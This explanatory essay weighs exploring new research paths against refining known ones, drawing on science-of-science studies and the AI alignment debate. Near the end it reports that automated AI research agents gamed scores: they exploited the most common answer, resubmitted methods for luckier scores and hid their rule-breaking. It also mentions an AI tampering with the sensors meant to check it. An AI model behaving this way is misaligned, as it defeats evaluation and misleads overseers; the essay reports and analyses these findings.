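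*The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* describes a similar pattern. Scientists combined only a small share of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and they made discoveries faster where the facts were already close together in the citation network. The article acknowledges that many of the missing combinations may lead to negative results, in which case some of what looks like excessive caution is good judgement.

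### Exploring first, then focusing

A scientist who explores may not benefit until several papers later, so Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied whole careers rather than single papers in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*. A *hot streak* is a period in which someone produces a cluster of unusually successful work. Liu and colleagues identified artists' hot streaks by auction prices, film directors' by audience ratings, and those of 20,040 scientists by the citations each paper received within ten years.

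They grouped each scientist's papers into topics according to the references the papers shared, and measured how widely the scientist's work was spread with

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n

where pᵢ is the share of the papers on topic i and n is the number of papers. H is 0 if every paper is on the same topic and 1 if each is on a different one. For example, six papers divided equally among three topics give an H of 0.61, while five papers on one topic and one on another give 0.25.

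Before his hot streak, the chemist John Fenn worked on many different problems and had an H of 0.55. During the streak, his H fell to 0.25 because he concentrated on electrospray ionization, a way of giving large molecules an electric charge so that they can be weighed. That work won him a share of the 2002 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

Fenn's career fits a pattern that Liu and colleagues found among scientists, artists and directors. Before a hot streak, scientists worked on more varied topics than usual, and during it they worked on fewer. When scientists explored and then focused, the chance that a hot streak began was 19.2 per cent above the baseline. When they explored without then focusing, or focused without exploring first, the chance was below the baseline.

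A hot streak is somewhat more likely to begin when a scientist moves from exploring to focusing. If the chance at a typical point in a career were 10 per cent, it would be about 12 per cent at that transition.

It is also unclear whether focusing on a topic leads to important discoveries or follows from them, since a scientist who finds something important has an obvious reason to keep working on it. If the discovery comes first, someone who has explored for a few years and found nothing wouldn't gain anything by picking a topic and concentrating on it. However, Liu and colleagues found that the topic scientists eventually focused on tended not to be the most recent, most cited or most popular of those they had explored. This suggests that they weren't simply following their latest success, although a good topic may take years to attract citations.

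People who explored, found nothing and gave up are also largely missing from the data. For example, Liu and colleagues included only artists with careers of at least ten years.

Another career study seems to point the opposite way. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They measured how often each physicist changed topics from one paper to the next. The physicists with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage of their careers. The most productive physicists switched less than average in their first twelve years and more than average later.

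The two studies measure different things. A physicist who writes three papers on one topic and then three on another switches once, while one who alternates between them switches five times. Both have the same H, and neither has explored more. So frequent switching is partly a sign of working on several topics at once. Zeng and colleagues found that this has become more common, although the number of topics in a typical career has stayed about the same. Their results are better evidence against constantly switching back and forth than against spending a few years exploring.

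Still, young researchers have reason for caution, because people who switch topics often early on tend to publish less over their careers. Zeng and colleagues found only correlations, and everyone in their sample had many publications. They also suggested that frequent switchers may get fewer citations because colleagues don't think of them as leaders in any one field, in which case their work may be just as good.

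If the order does matter, two scientists who each spend half of a ten-year period exploring could get different results. One might explore for five years and then focus, while the other changes topics every few months throughout. Liu and colleagues' results suggest the first would do better. They also found that scientists worked in smaller teams before a hot streak and in larger ones during it. A funder could copy this pattern by giving small groups a few years to explore and then a larger grant for the direction they choose. The four researchers have money for only one year, so they probably wouldn't finish exploring.

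### Funding that tolerates failure

Scientists can explore for a few years only if someone will pay for it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, funds people instead of projects. It usually appoints scientists for several years at a time, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) are generally for a particular project and are hard to renew without results.

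Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, used this difference to study how funding affects what scientists do. They compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. HHMI chooses exceptional people, so a comparison with ordinary NIH grant holders would mostly have reflected that selection. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose earlier records most resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and then compared how each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments.

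The HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 per cent more papers in the most cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than each scientist's own least-cited earlier paper. The subjects of their papers also changed in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of research.

Azoulay and colleagues saw the increase in flops as a sign that HHMI scientists were taking bigger risks. If HHMI had merely picked people who were about to do well, we would expect fewer flops. But the number of flops rose by about as much as the total number of papers, so flops made up roughly the same share of the work as before. The share of top papers grew by about 40 per cent. The scientists seem to have had more big successes without failing at a higher rate, so the increase in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than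 it first appears.

HHMI's selectors may also have noticed promise that didn't show up in the scientists' earlier records, and matching on those records can't rule this out. HHMI support brings money and prestige as well as time and freedom, and prestige alone can attract citations. So a funder that only made its grants longer and more forgiving might not get similar results.

The scheme is even harder to copy in a field without a paradigm. HHMI can tolerate failure because it gives freedom to people who have already done excellent work by standards that other biologists accept. Choosing people with such records helps because a funder can't tell a sensible risk from a lack of effort. A young field may have nobody with such a record, or several people whose records impress only members of their own school of thought.

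### AI tools and the range of topics

Changes in research tools can also affect how widely a field explores. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, from older machine learning to recent chatbots, and found about 311,000.

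Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Those who went on to lead a research project also did so 1.37 years sooner. But the papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues measured this with a program that represents each paper as a point in space, with similar papers close together. Samples of papers that used AI spread out 4.63 per cent less than samples of papers that didn't.

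Data availability seems to explain much of this. Hao and colleagues found that scientists were more likely to use AI on topics with plenty of data, while a topic's earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference. This could encourage streetlighting, because moving to such topics may help scientists' careers, and an unfamiliar path usually has little data. Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which they took as a sign that researchers were crowding around popular results without building on each other's work.

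The figure of 4.63 per cent compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much, especially since only 0.75 per cent of the papers used AI. Papers that share any particular method would probably cover less ground than papers in general. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and that they missed papers that used AI without mentioning it. Most of their evidence comes from older forms of AI, so newer tools may have different effects.

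A tool can also draw researchers to neglected topics if it supplies the missing data. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to proteins with known structures. They found no such shift in early drug development. Still, a funder who wants researchers to explore may do better to pay for data on neglected topics than to ask them to be more adventurous.

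### What citations can't measure

A citation shows that somebody in an existing field noticed a paper and thought it worth mentioning. In a mature science, the people who cite a paper usually share standards for judging it, so citations are somewhat related to usefulness. That relationship is much weaker in a field without a paradigm.

Suppose a field has one school with 200 members and another with 20, and that one in ten members of a school cite each good paper from that school, while nobody outside it does. A good paper from the large school gets 20 citations, and an equally good one from the small school gets 2. A paper that opens an unfamiliar path starts with no school, so until it attracts followers, its low citation count shows only that the path is unfamiliar.

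Even established fields can be slow to recognize novel work. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers were more likely to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. If they had counted only citations from each paper's home field, much of this advantage might have disappeared. A young field that few outsiders read would have few other readers to notice the work it overlooked.

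A mistaken paper can also collect many citations if enough researchers believe it. For decades, most researchers accepted the 1954 study that found no bacterial cause for stomach ulcers. Anyone who used citations to choose a research path in 1970 would probably have overlooked the correct explanation, bacteria.

Citation studies undervalue exploring if fields are slow to recognise novel work, and overvalue it if failed projects go unpublished. Nobody knows which error is larger, so a funder shouldn't assume that novel work in a field without a paradigm will also have 40 per cent higher odds of a big hit. The delay in recognition is more likely to carry over, and may well be longer, because people without shared standards need more time to agree that something has succeeded.

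We can avoid some of these problems by checking whether results are true instead of counting their citations. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* compared tens of thousands of published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of large-scale experiments. Claims were more likely to match the experiments if they came from loosely connected groups that used different methods and drew on different earlier work. This is a reason to value variety even if nobody makes a spectacular discovery, because independent approaches can expose errors they don't share. But the comparison was possible only because biologists broadly accept the large-scale experiments as a fair test, and rival schools in a young field may not agree on any such test.

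## The dispute in AI alignment research

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people want, including systems that become more capable than the people overseeing them. Many call their field pre-paradigmatic because they disagree about which problems are central and what would count as solving them.

Some AI alignment researchers want the field to explore many more untried directions, some recommend particular promising ones, and others think the right mix depends on how hard alignment turns out to be and how much time is left.

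### Mistakes in the right direction

In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Adam Shimi (2022) wrote that he wouldn't bet on any existing alignment proposal but thought the field was making progress. He argued that research usually advances when people propose odd and inadequate ideas and others later keep a small part of each, and rarely through one clearly correct insight. Copernicus's system, for example, at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Shimi's title comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who envied his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes that mostly went in the right direction.

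Shimi explains his doubts about each of seven lines of alignment research but says he wants more work on all of them. He argues that each researcher is good at finding certain kinds of evidence, and that any one angle yields diminishing returns. He therefore dislikes a question people in the field like to ask: which researcher would you most want ten copies of?

Suppose the best researcher finds ten useful clues, and each additional copy of her finds half as many new ones as the copy before. Ten copies would find about 20 clues. Ten weaker researchers working from different angles, each finding four new clues, would find 40. But if only four of the ten angles yield anything, the varied group finds 16, fewer than the copies. Shimi's argument therefore holds only if a fairly high share of the angles are productive.

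He improves the odds by being selective. The researchers he praises all understand what he considers the basic problems of alignment. He is therefore defending many approaches to those problems, a narrower position than giving equal weight to every untried idea.

Readers who replied to Shimi mostly agreed that variety was good, but one warned that people who deliberately pursue it may give up principled thinking too early. The same reader noted that many brilliant ideas looked like garbage at first, but so did many ideas that really were bad. Another objection was that alignment researchers need to solve one particular problem. A professor who lets a student play with dyes can be pleased with any discovery, but a method that is useful for something else doesn't make AI safe.

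Another reader thought at least a few people should try to prove that alignment is impossible, as Gödel proved that mathematicians couldn't have the complete and consistent system they wanted. This path is unfamiliar, but a valid proof would be a negative result that nobody could blame on a badly run trial. People could still argue about whether its assumptions fit real AI systems.

### AE Studio's neglected approaches

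AE Studio, a technology company, runs a grant-funded alignment team that looks for overlooked ideas. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* gives ten examples that the team thought were probably worth pursuing, even if other groups were better suited to some of them. One is to work out how human brains produce empathy and other prosocial behaviour, and use the findings to align AI.

AE Studio argues on its website that most plausible research directions are unexplored, while talent and money go to a handful of agendas. In its view, any single overlooked idea is unlikely to be the answer, but a team that tries enough of them has a much better chance of success.

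The arithmetic supports this if the team can try many approaches. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, ten give an 18 per cent chance of at least one success, and 35 give about an even chance. An outside summary, Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, estimates that the programme has about 15 full-time staff, so it can test only a few ideas properly at a time.

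The approaches may not be independent either. AE Studio prefers methods that make a model more capable as well as better aligned, because it expects developers to keep those methods as they improve their models. If making a model safer usually makes it less capable, many of these approaches could fail for the same reason.

AE Studio also says that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. Even if this is right, doubts about the known paths are not evidence for any particular unfamiliar one. If two paths need the same resources and success is equally valuable, a known path with a 5 per cent chance of success is a better choice than an untried one with a 1 per cent chance.

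The programme has completed several projects. AE Studio's *AE and AI Alignment* describes a paper on neural networks that learn to predict their own internal states as an additional task. The team also developed self-other overlap, which trains a model to have similar internal representations when it reasons about itself and about others. AE Studio argues that this could make AI more prosocial, because researchers have linked a similar overlap in human brains to prosocial behaviour. A later paper applied the idea to making AI agents honest.

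This shows that a small team can turn neglected ideas into papers and methods that other people can examine, but not that any of the methods will work on a system more capable than its overseers. To judge how well the programme explores, we would also need to know which approaches the team tried and dropped.

### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argued that most alignment researchers are streetlighting. The term comes from a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

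Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who have similar training and spend a few months on their first projects. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check it. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer.

After a few months, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has small but tangible results. Wentworth thinks Bob hasn't made progress on any problem that is likely to matter. But Bob feels he is getting somewhere and funders can see his results, so he continues and they keep paying him.

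Repeated over a whole field, this can leave most researchers on easier problems, even if nobody thinks those problems are more important. Suppose a hundred newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. In each funding round, 10 per cent of those on the hard problem and 80 per cent of those on the easy one have something to show, and funders renew only those people's grants. After one round, five people remain on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one. After two, we should expect 32 on the easy problem and probably nobody on the hard one.

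A third character, Carol, shows how the same thing can happen before any funder is involved. She is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge, and she realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Researchers would then be unable to detect some failures, so they couldn't learn from them by trial and error. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to start, and goes back to something easier. Wentworth thinks people like Carol flinch away from the hard problem first and find reasons afterwards, such as that future AI systems will solve it.

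His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He says they often see a way into the hard problems because they can borrow mathematical tools from problems they already know. He also wants them to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they reward each other for progress on the core problems.

Wentworth wants new methods applied to the problems he already considers central, not exploration in general. This fits his earlier claim that experienced researchers converge on the same problems. By his standard, someone on an untried path that avoids those problems is streetlighting too.

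### Replies to Wentworth

The example assumes that Alice's and Bob's prospects are known. One commenter thought Wentworth was far too confident about both, because nobody has proved that eliciting latent knowledge is hopeless or that debate can't contribute to a solution. If the commenter is right, Alice may have stopped at the first serious obstacle, and Bob may be on a good path.

Alice's months needn't be wasted even if she was right to stop. She learned why the problem is hard, and several commenters wanted researchers to publish this kind of result. If she writes it up, the next person can start where she stopped. But her funders would have to treat the write-up as a result, and Wentworth argues that they tend not to.

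Wentworth blames student clubs in the effective altruism movement for bringing mostly ordinary science undergraduates into the field. A commenter objected that only about 20 per cent of participants in the last four or so rounds of MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, had been undergraduates, and that about half of those it accepted were working professionals. These figures cover only one programme and don't show how many participants had the mathematical background Wentworth wants.

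Another commenter doubted that technical skill was the main shortage and thought that a willingness to stay confused for years matters most in a pre-paradigmatic field. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory, and Darwin also went for years without publishable results on his main question. Someone else worried about survivorship bias, since many people may be just as obsessed with ideas that lead nowhere.

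This makes funding difficult. Suppose one in twenty people who stay confused for five years eventually solves something important. A funder then pays for a hundred years of work for each success, nearly all of it by people who will never produce one. That might still be worth the money, but the funder can't tell for a long time whether the rate is one in twenty or one in two thousand.

One commenter suggested giving some new researchers a year or two of unconditional funding, so they don't have to apply for a grant every six months. Alice would then have time to keep working on her problem, although two years is still much less than ten. Another commenter proposed asking forecasters how much MIRI, the early alignment organisation, will like a piece of research in five years' time, and funding work with above-average forecasts. This would let funders support work before it has visible results.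 But it would in effect use one school's judgement in place of the shared standards the field lacks, so only funders who trust MIRI would accept the forecasts.

Another commenter warned that persistence can also do harm. Theorists' lists of the hard problems differ. Paul Christiano, for example, once published 27 disagreements with the list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders. Most people's views of the problem are therefore probably wrong, and those who refuse to give up may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The commenter guessed that this had done as much harm to alignment research as streetlighting.

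### The case for experiments

Wentworth's strongest critics think alignment research improved when people moved away from theory. One called theoretical research on the supposed hard problems "a castle in the clouds" and said the field's worst mistake was waiting too long to experiment on real machine-learning models. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, similarly argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often from crude tricks, so progress in aligning these systems probably will too.

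Researchers who run experiments at least find out when some of their ideas fail, while a theorist can go on building a mistaken argument for years. Defenders of mixed empirical work add that new directions often appear while people are improving old ones. They also say that they combine experiments with theory to find new approaches.

Another commenter compared alignment with the history of language models. For years, sceptics said that neural networks only imitated understanding and that making them larger wasn't progress towards intelligence. Important papers on larger models got little attention when they came out. The commenter used this history to defend experimental work that doesn't address the hard problem directly. But making models larger was unpopular at the time, so the same history also gives researchers a reason to look at work that their colleagues dismiss.

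Some readers defended the drunk, who at least has a chance of finding his keys if they are under the light. Whether researchers should work on the more tractable problems depends on how solving each problem contributes to safety. Suppose a future AI system will be safe only if researchers solve both the ordinary problems and the hard core. Suppose also that they have a 90 per cent chance of solving the ordinary problems and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of solving the core, so the chance of a safe system is 9 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to the chance of solving the ordinary problems would raise the chance of a safe system to 10 per cent, while adding ten points to the chance of solving the core would raise it to 18 per cent.

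A given improvement in the chances of solving the core is therefore worth nine times as much as the same improvement on the ordinary problems. But Bob has still chosen well if a year of work improves the chances on the ordinary problems by more than nine times as much as it would on the core. His case is stronger still if a system might be safe without a solution to the core. People who accuse each other of streetlighting may therefore agree about which problem is harder but disagree about whether safety requires solving it.

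### What Anthropic recommends

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a list of known research paths called *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. In it, members of the company's alignment team described open problems they thought were important, including measuring what models can do and how well aligned they are, understanding how they reach their answers, monitoring them for harmful behaviour, and supervising models that know more than their overseers.

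Anthropic says that AI researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks often struggle to identify work they can do today that developers will find useful for future systems. Usefulness to developers is a sensible standard, because a safety method prevents nothing if no developer uses it. This standard also reduces the risk that a researcher will succeed without anyone recognising it.

But it lets developers decide what counts as promising. Wentworth gives a hypothetical example in which the head of an AI company consults two safety experts. One thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing to build AGI, while the other's views leave some room for racing. The company adopts a version of the second expert's views and continues to race. The example shows how a direction could become popular because it suits the people who pay for it, though it isn't evidence about any company's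 motives.

Anthropic doesn't present its list of research directions as comprehensive, and says it lacks the capacity to invest in many of them itself. The list includes research on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it really reached its answer, which Anthropic calls important but underexplored. Anthropic also suggests trying to detect inputs that a strong model understands and a weaker one doesn't, and knows of no earlier work on this problem.

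These projects are new, but they belong to familiar areas of research. Nearly all the list counts as exploitation of known paths if we classify by area, but a fair amount of it counts as exploration if we classify by project. A funder who promised half her money to unfamiliar paths could meet the target by classifying her grants more finely, without changing any of them.

Anthropic's general strategy is closer to the view that the choice to explore should depend on the payoffs. *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* describes a mix of research that should cover scenarios ranging from easy to extremely difficult. If alignment is easy, developers mostly need to improve and apply existing methods, and a radically new approach adds little. If it is extremely difficult, those methods may fail even if carried out well. The right mix therefore depends on how likely each scenario is and how much additional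 work would help in it, and alignment researchers disagree about both.

### How much time is left

For alignment researchers, the horizon is the time they have to find a solution before AI systems become powerful enough that an alignment failure could be catastrophic. In 2022, Shimi put this deadline 5 to 15 years away, between 2027 and 2037. He thought this was a reason to speed up science rather than give up on basic research.

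One of Wentworth's commenters concluded instead that if five years or less remain, it makes much more sense to work within current methods, because AI developers won't adopt a new paradigm overnight. Wentworth thinks the deadline affects which research is good enough. He said interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

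So the horizon that matters is shorter than the time until the deadline. In the earlier example, exploring an untried path with a 30 per cent chance of success was worthwhile over three years or more, but that assumed researchers could use a good path as soon as they recognised it. An alignment method that takes four years to develop and another two for developers to adopt is useless unless the deadline is more than six years away.

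A funder who is unsure about the deadline shouldn't plan only for the average forecast. If the deadline is equally likely to be 5 or 25 years away, a method that takes 6 years has a 50 per cent chance of being too late, even though the average forecast is 15 years.

The table shows how much the new method must be worth, if it arrives in time, to match work on a known path. We assume this work is worth 1 if the deadline is near. If the deadline is distant, the work might still be worth 1, or it might be worth nothing because AI has changed too much.

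| Chance that the deadline is distant | If work on the known path stays useful | If it becomes obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.25 |

A researcher who thinks the deadline is probably near should work on a new method only if it would be several times as valuable as an existing one. If the researcher instead thinks the deadline is probably distant and today's methods won't last, the new method is the better choice even if it would be only a quarter as valuable. Two researchers can therefore agree on how valuable each method would be and still choose differently because they disagree about the deadline.

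A field can divide its researchers between work that would help within five years and work that would take much longer, so it doesn't have to agree on one deadline. The first few people on each will probably add the most. Researchers who expect a distant deadline are the obvious choice for the slower work.

### Automated researchers and cheaper trials

AI systems have begun to make some alignment trials much cheaper, which is a reason to try more paths. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported an experiment with nine Claude-based AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

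They worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the share of a performance gap it closed. For example, if the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would be right 80 per cent of the time after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 70 per cent scores 0.5.

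Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Some of the agents' successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail, which is further evidence that experts can misjudge how promising a path is.

Wen and colleagues found that a team of agents did better when people gave each agent a different research direction to start from. The team without directions soon converged on a few ideas, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. The experiment covered only one problem and one dataset, but its result matches the simulations in which scientists did badly when too many of them worked on the same ideas.

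The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another of the agents' ideas failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top-performing ideas on one of Anthropic's larger models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the mathematics test, for example, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often correct.

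A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. It gave agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small language models, such as deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. For each method they tried, the agents trained a model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the model on three to five tests.

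Each method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each test. A method that closes half the gap on each of three tests scores 0.5. One that closes 90 per cent on two tests and nothing on the third scores zero, so agents couldn't succeed by improving only some of the results. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the result on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

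Twenty-eight experienced researchers also spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the people couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 had been equally good, luck alone would have made the best one look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

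The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training models, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. At that price, a funder can afford to test ideas that will probably fail.

It is less clear that she should ask for as much variety as possible. Chen and colleagues found that scores kept rising while the range of ideas stayed about the same or narrowed slightly. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. These findings don't refute the April result, because Chen and colleagues didn't compare varied teams with uniform ones, and their agents had already read a broad survey of existing methods. Variety may help most when agents would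 otherwise all start in the same place.

### When nobody can score the result

Chen and colleagues chose problems for which tests already existed. They set aside harder ones where people can't reliably tell whether a method worked, such as eliciting latent knowledge, the problem Alice gave up on. So the agents have mostly made Bob's kind of work easier.

Making ideas easier to generate doesn't help much if people can't judge them. Suppose agents produce 1,000 proposals for Alice's problem, one of which is good, and a reviewer approves every good proposal but also 5 per cent of the bad ones. She will approve about 51 proposals, each with only a 2 per cent chance of being the good one. Somebody still has to examine all of them more carefully. If the agents produce ten times as many proposals of the same quality, there will be about 510 to examine.

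Agents can make this worse by learning what reviewers like. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs, even though the tests were scored. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their rule-breaking. People caught these cases because they had clear rules and could use another AI system to inspect the code. A persuasive mistake is much harder to catch when nobody knows what a correct answer looks like.

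Researchers can use agents on a hard problem by turning part of it into a problem with a score, as weak-to-strong supervision attempts to do. They choose questions whose answers they know, hide the answers from the agents, and use them only to score the results. Wen and colleagues think that designing such tests is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research. But a method that works on questions people can answer may fail on questions they can't, so researchers still have to argue that the test resembles the real problem. In a pre-paradigmatic field, they have trouble agreeing on arguments of this kind.

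Agents could also help indirectly. Wen and colleagues point out that working on well-specified problems leaves researchers less time for vaguer, riskier ones that need human judgement. If agents take over the well-specified problems, researchers could work on problems like Alice's. But they could also use the agents to produce many more results like Bob's, and funders who reward visible output would encourage them to. Funders who want researchers to work on harder problems instead will probably have to pay them before they have anything to show.
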